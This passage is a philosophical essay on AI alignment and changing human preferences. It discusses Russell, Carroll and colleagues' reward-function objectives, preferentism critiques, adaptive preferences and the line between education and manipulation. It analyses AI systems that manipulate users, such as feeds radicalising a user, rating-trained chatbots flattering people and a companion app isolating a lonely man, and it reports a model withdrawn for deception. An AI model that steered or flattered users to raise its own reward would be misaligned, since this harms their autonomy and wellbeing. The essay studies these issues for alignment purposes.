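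One could object that the scores leave out something that matters, such as the difference between exercise and indoctrination. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. Their argument fits Russell's own examples well, because knowing how strongly Ulysses and the people of 2099 hold their earlier and later preferences would not explain why the earlier ones take priority in one case and the later ones in the other.

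### Eight objectives compared

The paper compares eight objectives, and each of them goes wrong somewhere:

| Objective | Why it seems reasonable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person living through a moment should judge it | Makes it worthwhile to turn Bob into a believer |
| Final reward | People judge best in hindsight | Lets the machine shape its own judge, even in a single step |
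| Initial reward | Ignoring later preferences should remove the reason to change them | Locks people in, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences people would have developed without the machine | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Serves people at each moment but forbids altering how their preferences develop | Often leaves the machine little to do |
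| Myopic reward | A machine that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | Makes the machine less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | Serves the one self whose judgment is correct | Somebody must choose that self, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | Acts only if no possible self would prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

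Kahneman's experiment fits into the same scheme. Real-time reward sides with the experiencing self and final reward with the remembering self.

Some existing systems approximately optimise these objectives, though perhaps nobody chose them deliberately. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained for long-term engagement come close to optimising real-time reward, because users click on what they want at the time. Chatbots trained on human ratings come closer to optimising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may have flattered or misled them. Inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from behaviour) is similar to optimising initial reward if demonstrating the behaviour does not change the person. These matches are loose and depend on idealised assumptions. A chatbot trained on ratings can also count as myopic if each answer is treated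 as one step.

### How far ahead to plan

Bob's case depends on the third step, so one possible remedy is for machines to plan less far ahead. A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time to recover the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot go back after changing. They prove that if the machine can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon makes the change part of every best plan. The reason is the same as with the angrier feed, which made up for its initial loss over 100 days.

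Some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait earns more reward at the first step but leaves users disillusioned, so they respond less to later recommendations. A machine that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a system learn how to make people addicted. In one artificial example from the paper, influence increases reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so designers cannot assume that lengthening the horizon is always safer, or that shortening it is.

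It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system, which seems to make a series of one-step decisions, will end up behaving like a long-term planner if its predictions are accurate enough and the company repeatedly retrains it on the results of its own recommendations.

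### Requiring every self to agree

The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. A plan is acceptable only if it scores at least as highly as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the acceptable plans, the machine picks one that could not be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This develops Pettigrew's suggestion that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was beneficial. It is stricter than Sunstein's test, because approval that a nudge has created is not enough.

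The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. But for Bob, Derek and Diana, the rule permits only inaction. It would also prevent a machine from tying Ulysses to the mast, since the Ulysses who hears the Sirens wants to be untied. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

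Doing nothing is not always easy to define, either. For a social-media feed, it could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing random posts or having no platform, and the verdict on the same algorithm would depend on which baseline was used. For someone who has grown up with an AI assistant, it may be impossible to say what she would have wanted without one.

The examples are all small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems would fail in these ways. The model also assumes that the machine knows every reward function a person might have and how each action would change it. Carroll and colleagues reasonably argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because the problem remains even for a machine with perfect information.

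A more serious limitation, at least for Russell's purposes, is that θ includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences. Bob may rank complete futures as he did before but now hold false beliefs. If so, his case would be preference update rather than preference change, and a machine could serve him by asking what he would want if his beliefs were correct. According to the paper, changes in belief should generally not count as changes in reward, but current methods cannot reliably separate the two. Derek is a better example of preference change, though he too may only have discovered what being a poet is like.

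The model also does not explicitly represent meta-preferences. Its reward functions score the machine's actions and cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another. The model therefore has no direct way to express that Bob would accept being persuaded by good evidence but not by a stream of videos. Russell wants machines to learn this kind of information, and it might distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding it in future work. Until someone does, their results are stronger evidence against simple rules for choosing between selves than against Russell's proposal to judge the process of change.

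*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also treats alignment as underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count. It includes the way people's evaluations change in what a machine should be aligned with. This seems to fit cases like Ulysses better than picking one self or averaging several, but someone must still judge which ways of changing are acceptable.

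## Objections to making preferences the target of alignment

Some critics think machines should not aim at preferences at all, whereas the rules considered so far are all ways of choosing which of a person's preferences a machine should serve. These critics include Micah Carroll, who led the work on changing reward functions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call the view they oppose "preferentist", and cite Russell's book both as an example of it and as a frank account of its difficulties.

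### The reasons behind a preference

Their basic argument is that people prefer things for reasons. A person judges her options by values such as honesty, beauty or health, weighs those judgments against each other where she can, and arrives at a preference. The preference shows only which option came out ahead. A machine that learns it without the reasons will have no basis for extending it to a new situation, so the machine should aim at the values and treat preferences as evidence of them.

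Suppose two people always take the train instead of flying, one because she is afraid of heights and the other because he worries about the climate. When an airline introduces a clean fuel, he starts to fly and she does not. A machine with data only on their choices might infer that his preferences had changed, although he cares about the same things as before.

Russell has a good reply. He defines preferences as rankings of whole futures, and a future with clean aircraft differs from one without them, so the man's ranking already covered both cases. The ranking also includes the man's moral concerns, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are mistaken when, at one point, they list Russell among those who target only self-regarding preferences.

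Russell has also explained why he avoids the word "values". Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* prints Russell's response to an essay arguing that humanity has no single set of values to align machines with. In it, Russell quotes his own book, where he calls "putting in values" the mistake he wants designers to avoid, since they would probably get the values wrong. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, if necessary with billions of separate models. But he is warning against installing one moral code in every machine, while his critics want a machine to learn the values of the particular person it is helping.

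The reply preserves Russell's definition, since a ranking of whole futures covers everything a person cares about, but it makes the ranking too large for anyone to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of comparisons between entire histories of the universe would take up an enormous amount of space and give little or no guidance in a new situation. A machine needs something more compact, and a compact account of why the man ranks futures as he does will be an account of his reasons. Russell can easily accept this, because his machines may use any hypothesis that predicts what people prefer. Changing preferences are a harder problem for him, because a ranking made at one moment records which futures the man puts first but not what would count as a good reason for him to revise it.

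### Options that a person cannot rank

Russell imagines a person who watches films of two possible lives and can say either which she prefers or that she is indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people sometimes neither prefer one option nor are indifferent. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone who was indifferent should choose the second country if it offered an extra hundred dollars a year. For many people, the extra money would not decide the choice, because they have no common scale for freedom and money. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments that found such gaps in people.

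The standard defence of complete rankings is that anyone with gaps in their ranking can be exploited. Suppose the woman has a job offer in the rich country. She turns it down for a place in the democracy, which she cannot rank against it, and then gives that up for a worse-paid job in the rich country, which she cannot rank against the democracy either. She has agreed to every step and ended up with a worse offer than she started with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley answers that she can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt his answer. She would then refuse the worse-paid job, so rationality does not require her to fill the gap.

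Russell could drop the assumption that preference rankings are complete without giving up much else. He could also reply that somebody has to choose even when a ranking is incomplete. In his response to Gardels, he says that conflicts between people call for trade-offs "whether the choice is made by an AI system, the UN, the Berggruen Institute" or God. That is true, but when the conflict is within one person, the machine can leave the choice to her.

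Gaps in a person's preferences matter for preference change because an assistant can influence the person's choices there without violating any earlier preference. If someone cannot rank two countries, an assistant that talks her into one of them has not acted against anything she wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about systems that steer people into particular careers because designers have programmed the systems to treat those careers as best.

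They also suggest using gaps in the machine's own preferences to remove the incentive to influence people. An assistant might, for example, earn 9 points for an easy task and 4 for a hard one. If it maximises its total over many tasks, it gains by persuading the user to ask for easier things. In the proposed design, which adapts Thornley's work on machines that do not resist shutdown, the assistant ranks two plans only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It therefore has no reliable tendency to bring about one set of instructions over another.

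This could work for instructions, though according to the paper nobody yet knows how to build it at scale. Extending it to preferences would be harder. A user can give the same instruction whatever the assistant did yesterday, but almost everything a useful assistant does alters her preferences slightly. If the assistant could compare only plans that led to exactly the same preferences, it would have very few to choose from.

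### Agreed rules for assistants

In place of preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They suggest that a good assistant:

- admits that it is uncertain what the person wants;
- helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option;
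- lets her values develop without manipulating or restricting them;
- refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

They argue that current training methods already work roughly like this. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they would like for themselves.

The norms should come from agreement among the people affected, a view philosophers call contractualist. This view is appealing because people who will never agree on how to rank all possible futures may still agree on rules for a particular kind of machine. Where negotiation would be too slow, the machine could work out what the parties would have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine and colleagues, develops this idea for machines with limited time and computing power, which would use shortcuts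 to approximate such an agreement.

Russell can object that a list of norms is one more objective that people can get wrong. "Do not manipulate the user" is no easier to specify than "make the user happy", and a capable machine could follow the wording and still do a lot of damage. The critics partly anticipate this. Their good assistant starts out uncertain, and they cite Russell's work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell for this idea, so the two sides are closer on this point than the paper's title suggests.

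Agreed norms also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines that adapt to norms "as they evolve", so someone must decide whether a machine should follow the norms of 2026 or those of 2040, and what to do if machines helped bring about the new ones. If a popular assistant gradually got its users accustomed to flattery, they might eventually agree to a rule that allows more of it. Still, changing a public rule is harder than changing one user's mind, because it takes many people, including some who do not use the assistant, and they can argue about it openly. Relying on hypothetical agreement weakens that protection, because the machine itself estimates what everyone would accept.

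*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick models of value". A thick concept, such as courage or cruelty, both describes and evaluates something, whereas "preferred" only ranks one thing above another. A thick model could help with the two train passengers, since it would record the man's concern for the climate and show that his new habit expresses an old value. It would help less if he stopped caring about the climate. A machine would then have a richer description of the change, but it would still need a way to judge whether the change was good.

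### Preferences formed under deprivation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. His example was Aesop's fox, which decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster asked why a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants if a lack of options has produced those wants. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the same point about poverty and the position of women. A woman who has never had a chance of schooling may say that she is content without it, and a survey of satisfaction would not reveal a problem. Sen and Nussbaum would rather look at what people are able to do and be.

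Applied to Russell's proposal, the argument goes like this:

1. Deprivation and power can shape what people want.
2. Wants formed in this way are a poor guide to what is good for the people who have them.
3. A machine that serves current preferences treats these wants like any others.
4. So it will help to keep deprived people where they are.

Russell accepts the first premise, as his remark in *If We Succeed* about culture and propaganda shows. The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought adaptive preferences into the debate about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), as one reason to look beyond preferences. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, he would rather have a machine act as morality requires, with the individual or society defining what that is. Letting society define it is a weak point, at least if nothing else constrains the definition. If a society has taught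 its women to want little, the way it defines what a machine ought to do may well reinforce that lesson.

Russell's best reply is to deny the third premise. A woman who left school at twelve, like every other girl in her village, might now say that she does not want evening classes. Her answer is only evidence of how she ranks whole lives, and it is weak evidence because she has never seen the alternative. If she could watch films of both lives, she might choose the one with an education. Russell reports that in assistance games, a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which give the person more options. Such a robot could make sure that classes are within her reach and leave her to decide whether to go, and Sen and Nussbaum would have little reason to object.

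In the same essay, however, Russell lists "inaction" and "social structures" among the kinds of behaviour from which machines should learn preferences, and says that a robot will generally avoid disturbing things whose value it does not know. If a village has never sent its girls to secondary school, a machine could easily take this social structure as a sign that the villagers, including the girls, want things that way.

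Russell would say that the machine must take into account how the evidence came about. In his example, a chess player makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose, so the machine has to allow for the player's limited ability to calculate. But it can safely assume that chess players want to win, whereas for the village it would need some idea of what the women would want under fairer conditions, which is the point in dispute.

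Some people would also keep their adaptive preferences after seeing the two films. The woman might understand exactly what an education would bring and still feel that it was not for someone like her. Forcing one on her would do little to defend her autonomy, so the machine should probably respect her answer and keep the classes open in case she changes her mind.

A further problem arises if a husband wants his wife to stay at home, because a machine that adds up everyone's preferences would count his wish too. In his response to Gardels, Russell says that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that he must be killed, and that this limits the weight such beliefs can have. That is surely right, but a simple sum of preferences contains no such limit. Russell has to add it, or show that people's combined preferences would always produce it.

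### Telling education from manipulation

Nora Ammann's series of essays *The Value Change Problem* (2023) starts from the fact that people's values can change in both legitimate and illegitimate ways. Capable AI systems will be able to cause both kinds of change, so they need a standard for telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. People's preferences do not seem able to provide that standard, since a person may oppose a change for the better beforehand or approve of a change for the worse afterward.

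A machine can handle some preference changes by estimating what someone would want if she knew more or had thought harder. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also change because they drift, because people choose to change them, or because people take up a new way of life. In these cases, the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones. By their standard, a good assistant lets values change through "normatively acceptable" kinds of exploration and reflection, but this standard does not specify what makes them acceptable.

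A more definite standard, in keeping with Ammann's interest in changes that people make for themselves, would ask whether the person can see what is influencing her, question it and turn back. Two invented cases show how it works:

- **Education.** A seventeen-year-old from a devout family asks an AI tutor about ethics. The tutor explains the arguments on several sides, including her family's, and suggests that she discuss them at home. After a year, she wants a different kind of life.
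- **Manipulation.** A companion app learns that a man talks to it more when he has fallen out with his friends. It keeps returning to their quarrels and seldom mentions the times they made up. Everything it tells him is true. After a year, he would rather spend his evenings with the app.

The student's case meets the standard because she knows what the tutor is doing and can argue with it or stop. The man's case does not, because he doesn't know why the app chooses its topics and is losing the friends who might have told him something was wrong. The standard classifies both cases correctly without requiring a judgment about which life either of them ought to prefer.

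It works less well for small children. A four-year-old cannot seriously question being taught to share, yet few people think it is illegitimate to teach her. Saying that she will be glad of the lesson later does not distinguish her case from the man's, since he may also be glad of his evenings with the app.

Russell could accept the standard but say that it comes from preferences. Most people would reject the app's method if someone described it to them, and a machine could learn this as a meta-preference. This reply works for the man, who presumably never wanted an app to turn him against his friends, but not for a member of a sect who has learned to want no influence except the leader's. Anyone who says that the member's meta-preference should count for less is appealing to something other than what the member wants.

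Russell can fairly ask where a standard of legitimacy comes from and who has the authority to apply it. A machine that could set aside people's wishes whenever it judged them illegitimate would be dangerous even if its standard were good. Making the machine uncertain about the standard might keep it cautious, but it still would not know what to look for. In the paperclip game, Harriet knows the number that Robbie is uncertain about, but no one has that kind of knowledge about which changes are legitimate.

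### Russell's position in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests found it deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview that The Information published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he first used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regretted it. He thinks the term leads people to suppose that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that designers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

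Russell's claim that perfect alignment is unattainable mostly restates *Human Compatible*. The machine in that book tries to satisfy people's preferences without ever being sure what they are, and Russell wrote there that its predictions would be "highly uncertain and incomplete". He can therefore make the claim and keep all three of his principles. But he has changed his view of the word "alignment", which he now thinks encourages the misunderstanding.

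Russell's objection to one-time alignment also has a basis in his earlier work. He explains that if a machine can learn nothing more about what people want, it may as well average over the possibilities and pursue the result as a fixed objective. If more evidence can arrive, this shortcut is no longer valid, because the machine would lose the chance to correct itself. He therefore describes his approach as one in which information keeps flowing from people to machines while the machines are running.

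Continuous learning helps when preferences change, because a machine that stopped learning in 2026 would keep serving the preferences people had in 2026. But it does not determine whether the machine should follow a particular change, especially one the machine caused. The companion app could update its model of the man every evening and correctly infer that he wanted more of its company, even if the app had caused him to want it.

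Russell's policy proposal has a similar limitation. InternetUA reports that he criticised a suggestion by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. Certification might well have caught the deception that OpenAI found. It would be less likely to catch an influence on users that takes a year to appear, so regulators would have to keep checking models after release.
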